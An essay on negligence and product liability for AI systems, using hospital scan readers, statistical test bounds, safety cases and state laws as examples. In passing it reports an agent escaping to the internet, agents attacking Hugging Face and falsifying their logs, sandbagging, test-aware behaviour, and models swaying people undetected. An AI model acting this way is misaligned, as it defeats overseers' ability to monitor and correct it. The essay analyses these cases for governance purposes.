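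In *Your AI Breaks It?* (2024), Weil proposes punitive damages after near misses. If an AI system does modest harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe, the developer would pay for the catastrophe it risked. How well this works depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, the damages could cover a harm 1,000 times larger than the maximum insurable harm. With ten, they could cover a harm only ten times larger than that maximum, and Weil concedes that they would then probably not deter the worst risks.

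Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability*, would apply different rules to different harms. Ramakrishnan's compromise keeps negligence but changes what the victim has to prove. If a model clearly malfunctions, for example by stealing or by encouraging a child to commit suicide, a jury could infer carelessness from that alone, but the developer could still try to show it had been careful. This would help the victims of an agent's fraud without making a developer pay for every plausible diagnosis that turns out to be wrong.

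### Judging the system by its record

A court could also judge the system by how often it hurts people, rather than judging the overseer's conduct. Diamantis (2025), in *Reasonable AI*, proposes that the law treat an algorithm as negligent if it causes injury more often than the combined average for humans and AI systems doing the same task. Comparing it only with humans would be too lenient, because AI should do better than people at many tasks, and there are often too few other AI systems to compare it only with them.

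The standard becomes stricter as better systems spread. Suppose doctors seriously misread 25 scans in every 1,000, existing AI systems misread 10, and each misreading injures a patient. If AI reads a tenth of all scans, the average is 0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 10 = 23.5 per 1,000. If AI reads nine-tenths, the average falls to 11.5. A new system that misreads 15 scans in 1,000 would meet the standard in the first case but not in the second.

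This suits an opaque system, since nobody needs to know how it works or what a doctor could have seen. But the result depends heavily on what the system is compared with. Ramakrishnan points out that if nearly all competent doctors rely on the same model, comparing its error rate with theirs means comparing it with itself. The average in Diamantis's test would have the same flaw, because a model that read every scan could never do worse than average, even if it got worse each year.

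General-purpose systems may have no sensible point of comparison. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI assistant that runs a house and accidentally burns it down, and an agent that builds a video website and fills it with illegal pornography. No group of humans does either job in the same way. It is also unclear whether to compare the agent with others built on the same model, others with the same computing power, or others doing the same work.

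Judging systems against a single average also treats victims unevenly. With an average of 11.5 injuries per 1,000 scans, a company whose system caused 12 might have to pay for all of them, while one whose system caused 11 would pay for none. A system with an excellent record could make a mistake that any medical student would have caught, and the patient would get no compensation. Hospitals that send their hardest cases to the AI would make it look worse than it is.

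The hospital's case is partly easy to fix. A court could compare the hospital's system with what else it could have used for the same patients, including rival systems and doctors working alone, instead of with the average. The court would then have a comparison even if one model read every scan. The system's record should be an additional test, however, because a hospital with a good system can still be careless about checking patients' names. For an agent that might cause one enormous accident, a short record without accidents is very little evidence of safety.

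### Holding back

If no check makes a system safe enough, the remaining precaution is not to use it. Weil thinks that following the best current practice may not be enough for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon or attack a power grid, and that the responsible course may be to wait until safety methods improve.

OpenAI has shown that a developer can pause work on its models. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. From 20 September to 1 October it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models, after one of them gained limited internet access. After *The T.J. Hooper*, a competitor would struggle to argue that it can't pause for a week or two. But a pause reduces risk only if the developer learns or fixes enough during it, and OpenAI's two-day pause in July did not prevent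 the attack on Hugging Face.

A short pause may not be enough for the strongest models. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Those models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been hard to control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

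The employees' fears would matter in court, although they do not prove that the models are too dangerous and the employees disagree among themselves. A developer that released such a model would, like Menlove, have been warned. If it then called the resulting harm unforeseeable, it would have to explain why its own staff had foreseen it.

Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic answered that restricting a model to internal use does not make it safe. The attack on Hugging Face supports that answer, since the agents involved were still being tested. Ramakrishnan warns that products liability, which mostly concerns things a company sells, would not cover harm from models used only inside the company. A developer that cannot contain a model may therefore have to stop running it, not just decline to sell it.

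Overseers can also hold a system back only in part. Ramakrishnan notes that Anthropic gave one powerful model first to selected users, including those who look after critical infrastructure, so that they could find and repair weaknesses before attackers had access to the model. Similarly, a hospital could begin with the kinds of scan where the system has the best record.

Waiting also harms patients. A hospital that delays the system in the earlier example for a year while it looks for a better check will make 150 more serious errors. If a hundred similar hospitals wait, there will be 15,000. Hardly any of these patients will sue, because their doctors made ordinary mistakes and nobody will tell them that a machine would have found the tumour. A hospital that thinks only about lawsuits will therefore wait too long. For a system like this one, reasonable care favours using it now and improving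 the checks while it is in use.

The scan reader's mistakes cause less widespread harm than those of the models that worry Axios' sources could. Each of its errors harms one patient, and the hospital can switch it off if its record gets worse. An agent that escapes may injure many people before anyone can stop it, and good results on ordinary work do not show how likely that is. A low error rate is therefore a strong reason to use the scan reader but only a weak reason to release the agent.

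That still leaves the patient whose tumour the better system missed. Vaccines raised the same problem, because they protect most people but injure a few. Ramakrishnan thinks it likely that liability drove some useful vaccines off the market. In 1986 the US Congress limited lawsuits against vaccine makers and created a programme, funded by a tax on each dose, that compensates injured people without proof of fault. A similar fund could pay patients whom approved AI systems misdiagnose. Ramakrishnan questions why such a scheme should cover only injuries caused by AI. A patient whose doctor missed the tumour without being careless needs the money just as much. The fund could cover both patients and charge each hospital by the number of serious errors its readers make, whether they are human or AI. The hospital would then pay for 100 errors with the system or 250 without it, so it would have no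 financial reason to choose the doctors.

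## What evidence of diligence should count

Until a legislature creates such a fund, a patient who wants compensation for a missed tumour usually has to prove that someone was careless. Nearly all the evidence is in the files of the hospital and the developer, and both benefit if those files show that they were careful.

### Who has to prove what

The claimant normally has to prove both breach and causation on the balance of probabilities. Courts ease this burden a little when the accident itself suggests carelessness, under the doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"). In *Scott v London and St Katherine Docks* (1865), bags of sugar fell on a customs officer outside a warehouse, and the court held that he did not need to know why they fell. If the defendant manages the thing that caused the accident, and such accidents do not ordinarily happen when people take proper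 care, the accident is evidence of negligence unless the defendant can explain it.

A missed tumour is weaker evidence, because careful hospitals miss some too. Berz adds that control over an AI system is usually spread among the developer, the firms that adapt it, the hospital and the doctor, so it is hard to say who was managing it.

One error is weak evidence of carelessness, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that nine out of ten hospitals are careful and each make 30 serious errors a year in 10,000 scans, while the tenth is careless and makes 100. Together they make 9 × 30 + 100 = 370 errors. Only 100 of these, or 27 per cent, happen at the careless hospital, and 30 of those 100 would have happened even with care. Carelessness therefore causes 70 of the 370 errors, or 19 per cent, which is well short of the balance of probabilities.

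A year's results are much stronger evidence. A hospital that averages 30 errors a year would almost never make 100 by chance, so a claimant who obtains the yearly figures has good evidence of breach. On these numbers, better checks would also have prevented 70 of the careless hospital's 100 errors. But Berz explains that English judges are reluctant to accept statistics alone as proof of causation, so it would help the patient to test whether a better check catches the error in the stored scan.

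### Missing records

In *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them in court, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. Courts still sometimes draw such adverse inferences from missing evidence.

Berz compares two recent English cases. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Co* (2010), an employer had never carried out the noise assessments that the law required, so the court took a more favourable view of the claimant's evidence. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), a call log was missing, but nobody had a duty to keep it, and the judge declined to draw an inference from its absence.

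Much therefore depends on what an overseer must record, and for how long. When the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect, deployers will have to keep a system's automatic logs for at least six months. The patient in the hospital case learned about the tumour after eight months. A hospital that deleted its logs after six would have destroyed the evidence before anyone knew it mattered. The retention period should depend on how long errors take to surface, which may be several years for a cancer scan.

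A useful record of one scan would include the system's version, its answer, whether the doctor had formed an opinion before seeing that answer, how long the doctor looked, and the reason for any change. With this record, an expert can run the same version on the same scan again, though the record will not explain why an opaque system made a mistake. Berz thinks courts may adjust what they expect of a claimant if the hospital kept no such record, so that a party who uses a black box cannot "hide inside it".

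### The EU's Product Liability Directive

In the European Union, part of the burden is about to move to developers. Directive 2024/2853 on defective products applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The claimant has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused an injury or another kind of damage that the directive covers, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claim is against the manufacturer, which here is the developer, and not normally against the hospital.

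Once the claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the developer fails to disclose that evidence
- the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm
- the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.

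The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant having to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions.

The patient with the missed tumour would still need to show more than the miss itself. A single miss is not an obvious malfunction in a system known to be imperfect, and a system that makes far fewer errors than doctors may be as safe as patients are entitled to expect. The case would be much stronger if the disclosed records showed that the system often missed one kind of tumour that rival systems found.

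The developer has a defence if the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not what the developer knew. National governments can exclude this defence in some circumstances.

*A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English case on the same defence in an earlier directive, suggests how the defence might apply to errors that nobody could have noticed. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. Experts knew that some donated blood carried the virus, but for part of the period they had no test to identify the infected bags. The judge rejected the defence because the risk was known, even though nobody could detect the virus in a particular bag. A developer that knows its system misses a certain kind of tumour is in much the same position. The doctor can answer a negligence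 claim by showing that the error on this scan was undetectable, but under the newer directive that answer would not help the developer if the weakness itself was known.

### What a clean test record proves

Developers and hospitals often point to a long run of tests without a failure. If a system fails on each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean run that long would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

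(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

When p is small, the left side is close to e^(−pn). The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so p is about 3/n. The table applies this to a hospital that reads 10,000 scans a year.

| Clean trials | Failure rate they support | Time to collect them in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Under 1% | 11 days |
| 3,000 | Under 0.1% | Nearly 4 months |
| 3,000,000 | Under one in a million | 300 years |

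If one trial fails, the hospital needs about 470 trials instead of 300 to support "under 1 per cent".

300 or 3,000 trials may be enough for an AI that reads medical scans, because the doctors it replaces make errors far more often than one time in a thousand. Testing alone cannot provide enough evidence for a system that could cause a disaster. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) note in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* that engineers typically have to show a failure probability of around one in a billion for systems capable of severe harm. By the same formula, that would take three billion trials without a failure.

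### What planted errors prove

The hospital can test its reviewers as well as its system. Suppose it plants 50 known errors among the doctors' ordinary work and the doctors catch 45, or 90 per cent. The sample is small, so the hospital should also report the uncertainty. Wilson's method, a standard way of calculating the uncertainty in a proportion, gives a 95 per cent interval of 79 to 96 per cent.

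That range matters more than it seems to, because missed errors harm patients. Doctors who catch 79 per cent of errors miss 21 in 100, about five times as many as the 4 missed by doctors who catch 96 per cent. With 180 caught out of 200, the interval narrows to between 85 and 93 per cent.

Planting all the errors in one busy week would also make errors far more frequent than usual, and doctors who keep finding mistakes stay alert. If the hospital spreads 50 planted errors over a year of 10,000 scans, about 100 of which already have wrong results, the share of wrong results rises only from 1 to 1.5 per cent. Someone has to correct each planted error before it can affect a patient.

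### When tests differ from real use

Both calculations account only for chance. If the tests don't resemble real use, the true rate can lie far outside the interval.

Suppose the planted errors resemble only 60 per cent of the system's real ones. The doctors catch 90 per cent of that kind but only 10 per cent of the rest, which involve patterns they cannot see. Their real catch rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58 per cent, although we would have estimated at least 79 per cent from the test. Similarly, a system that never fails on adults but misreads one in five children's scans would pass any number of trials on adults. If one patient in ten is a child, it fails on 2 per cent of all patients.

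The number of tests can also be misleading when the tests resemble one another. DeepMind used 11 tests to check whether its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances that it could use to get round limits. Barrett and colleagues counted about three distinct tests, because nine of the 11 checked whether the model would notice that it had to change a configuration file to finish its task.

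A more capable system may also recognise that it is being tested. If it behaves well only then, 300 clean trials are no evidence of how it behaves at other times, and running more would not help. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of a dangerous ability, which researchers call sandbagging. This is a serious worry with the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but not much of one with a scan reader.

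Testers can make a test harder to distinguish from real use. OpenAI replays records of real work done with Codex, its coding agent, to see how a new model would behave, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). A hospital can similarly mix test scans into the ordinary queue. Neither method guarantees that the system behaves the same way outside a test, so an overseer also needs evidence from actual use.

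### Evidence from daily operation

The table sets out six kinds of evidence that an overseer might bring to court.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Test record | How often the system fails on cases like those in the test | The cases may be unrepresentative, or the system may behave differently in tests |
| Planted errors | How many known errors reviewers catch | Real errors may be harder to see |
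| Independent evaluation | Whether people with less at stake reach the same conclusion | They may see only what the developer gives them |
| Logs and responses to warnings | What the overseer knew and how quickly it acted | Logs can be incomplete or false, and nobody may read them |
| Power to stop the system | Whether the overseer could act on what it knew | Staff may hesitate to use it |
| Compliance with a standard | Which procedures the organisation has | The procedures may catch few errors |

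Responses to warnings are especially useful evidence for a court because they show what people did when acting was inconvenient. OpenAI's account of an AI agent's escape on 20 September 2026, as reported by 日本時事新聞, includes the times of detection and response. The agent, which was working on a search task, exploited a badly configured network service to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job after two and a half hours.

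The 35-second switch that OpenAI has since built works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function in the program, and model output also stops if the central control system fails. This is good evidence that the company can actually stop a model. But a faster switch would not have helped much if staff spent most of those two and a half hours deciding what to do. The more valuable change may be that OpenAI now stops a job automatically when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet.

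A hospital can produce similar evidence by recording how long it took to restrict the system after the first cluster of late diagnoses. It could also run occasional drills in switching it off.

Independent evaluation need not be expensive. Barrett and colleagues reviewed DeepMind's argument with six people working about one day a week for three months, or roughly four months of one person's time. That is a trivial burden for a company of Google's size, so under the Hand formula a developer of a dangerous system would find it hard to justify having no outside review. But the team worked mainly from published documents and could not see any hazard analysis that DeepMind had not shared.

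Following a recognised standard is weaker evidence, because two hospitals could both satisfy the same standard for managing AI while doctors at one caught 90 per cent of errors and doctors at the other caught 9 per cent. Still, *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that voluntary standards already carry some legal force in the United States, because courts can use them to decide what reasonable practice is. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* draws on one such standard, the international ISO 42001.

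### Safety cases

A court or regulator also needs a way to weigh this evidence together. One option is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The nuclear and aviation industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a developer might argue that its system is not capable of catastrophic harm. Once systems become capable of such harm, the developer would have to argue instead that its safeguards work or that the system will not use its abilities to do harm.

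OpenAI adopted the idea after the attack on Hugging Face. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, states that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company is more cautious about full safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI harder to analyse than an aircraft or a reactor. By November it also required a safety review before a model moved from research to staff use, and another before public release.

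DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how such an argument works and where it can fail. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developer did not intend. In outline:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both basic situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans.
2. Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
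3. Therefore the model could not cause severe harm, even if it were misaligned.

Whether a model needs exceptional stealth to commit sabotage depends on human oversight. DeepMind reasoned that ordinary supervision had stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar supervision would have to be just as skilled. Barrett and colleagues objected that this baseline was "asserted, not demonstrated". DeepMind had described its evidence as threat modelling and examples, but its paper contained neither. The paper also did not specify who would review the model's work, who could stop it, or how quickly.

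The reviewers offered counterexamples that involved no stealth. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, and in 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes. The CrowdStrike example is stronger because the crash cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. Knight Capital lost about $460 million, which is below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm from financial loss.

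They also doubted that people would supervise a model as closely as they supervise employees, because a model works faster and produces more than people can read. In one of DeepMind's own tests, models swayed people's decisions without being detected 35 to 56 per cent of the time.

The review does not show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous. Barrett and colleagues praised DeepMind for publishing an unusually clear argument, and it was unclear whether the company had relied on that argument when deciding to deploy the model. But their objection applies to almost any developer or deployer that counts human review as a safeguard. If a hospital's safety case says that a doctor checks every result, it also needs to state what share of errors those checks catch.

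### What American statutes accept as proof

State laws in the United States mostly ask for documents. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Law | What it accepts or requires | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish summaries of its risk assessments, and report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
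| New York's RAISE Act | Similar frameworks, with incident reports within 72 hours | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| Colorado's AI Act of 2024 | Deployers and developers who took listed steps would have benefited from a presumption of reasonable care | Replaced in 2026, before those duties began, by a narrower law due to start in January 2027 |
| Texas's AI law | A defence for companies that find their own violations, for example through testing, or through internal review if they follow a recognised framework | In force since January 2026 |

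SB 53 and the RAISE Act concern catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, so neither would help a patient whose tumour was missed. Under SB 53, a developer largely writes the rules it must obey, which makes broken promises easy to identify. For example, Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accuses OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. However, a developer can limit its obligations by promising little.

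The law is modest partly because legislators gave up safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry (Winshell, *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025)). The state has since started to go further, and on 18 November 2026 the governor's office announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026)).

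Colorado's original act came closest to defining diligence. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk systems, and would have presumed that a company had done so if, among other steps, it ran a risk management programme and carried out regular impact assessments. These steps concerned what a company had assessed and disclosed, and none set a minimum for how well its reviewers caught errors.

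Texas's defence is narrower than the term "safe harbour" suggests. It applies only to the state's own prohibitions, so it does not protect a hospital from a patient's negligence claim. Those prohibitions mostly concern deliberate misuse, and only the attorney general can enforce them. One sensible feature of the defence is that a company benefits from looking for its own violations.

In ordinary negligence law, obeying a statute is evidence of care but usually not a complete defence. The same rule should apply here, because none of these laws measures whether oversight works.

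### Private certifying bodies

A legislature could instead let outside experts decide whether a developer has been careful enough. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments authorise several competing private bodies to certify developers. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that joined and met a heightened standard of care would be protected from tort claims over their customers' misuse of their models. Ball argues that private bodies could adapt faster than a government agency, and that they should assess the whole company because models now change almost weekly.

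The proposal would help courts because judges would not have to work out from scratch what a careful AI developer does, and the certifying body could see confidential evidence that a claimant never would. The main danger is that developers will favour whichever body has the weakest requirements. Ball includes safeguards against this, and the government could withdraw a body's authority, but it would need to know how often the companies each body certified later caused harm. The protection also covers only misuse by customers, so the developer of the scan reader would rightly remain liable for its own carelessness.

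Giving certified developers a rebuttable presumption of care would be safer than giving them complete immunity, because a claimant could still win by showing that the developer had hidden a failure from the certifying body or ignored a later warning.

California has begun to build the institutions such a scheme would need. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the governor signed two bills on 9 September 2026. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) explains that SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, which can assess AI systems and models. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 2029, after which only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was setting its own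 rules while national and international standards were still developing.

OpenAI supported both bills. Writing for the company in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says that frontier laboratories now "largely set their own rules" and that independent verification would help replace that system. But the audits may not go far enough, because the two laws define them as assessments of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. An auditor could confirm that a hospital has a review process without finding out how many errors the process catches.

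### How good records change the best liability rule

The right liability rule may depend on the records. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan, 2026) models an AI system that acts as a doctor instead of advising one. A patient may get worse because the system made a mistake, the patient did not follow its instructions, or the disease progressed.

If the record can separate these causes, the law can make the AI side pay for the harm its errors cause, which gives it the right incentive to take care. If the record shows only that the patient got worse, there may be no perfect rule. Making the AI side pay for every bad outcome would encourage it to be careful, but would also partly insure patients against the results of ignoring their treatment. In Chan's model, the best rule depends on the record and may be strict liability, negligence, a safe harbour, shared fault, or no liability at all.

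Responsibility is harder to assign when two causes act together. Chan argues that a court should then ask how much responsibility the system had at the margin, not simply which cause was more likely. In an invented example, a system's bad advice raises the risk of serious illness from 20 to 50 per cent for patients who take their tablets, and from 60 to 70 per cent for those who don't. Better advice would have lowered the risk by 30 percentage points in the first group and 10 in the second, so liability should be roughly three times as great for the first group.

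Chan also considers developers who design the record to protect themselves. A system might attach so many warnings to its advice that almost every patient ignores one and looks at fault in the log. In the hospital, a developer might record each time a doctor accepts a result but not how the result appeared on the screen.

This is a good reason not to let the developer alone decide what to record. The hospital should keep its own copy of the records, in a form regulators have specified, and link them to each patient's outcome. Logs of autonomous agents should also be kept where the agents can't alter them, since some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face falsified their logs.

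### When paperwork replaces care

The more a court relies on documents, the more reason overseers have to produce documents instead of finding errors. Kierans and colleagues describe how this happened in Japan's nuclear industry. Researchers who studied the industry before the Fukushima disaster of 2011 found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge, which allowed serious safety problems to persist while operators followed the formal procedures.

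Kierans and colleagues still favour more documentation. They point to aviation, where rules require every stage of a program's development to be documented and outsiders check the records. They argue that this made innovation easier by reducing uncertainty about liability. They also cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers, which found that thorough records of governance can reduce a nuclear operator's liability and make insurance easier to obtain. That finding could also be a reason for caution, because if good records reduce liability whether or not they reduce accidents, a careless company would want to have them too.

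Documents differ in how hard they are to produce without taking care. Anyone can write a policy, but it is much harder to produce a year of results from tests with planted errors, a dated decision to suspend the system for one group of patients, or an outside evaluator's criticisms with the changes that followed. Courts can give these records more weight and treat policies and training certificates as little more than background.

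This could discourage hospitals from measuring honestly. A hospital that finds a catch rate of 30 per cent creates evidence that a claimant will use against it, while one that never looked can plead ignorance. Some protection for hospitals that measure and act on the results would help. So would a legal duty to measure the catch rate, because a court could then treat a hospital that failed to measure it the way the court in *Keefe* treated the employer that never measured the noise.
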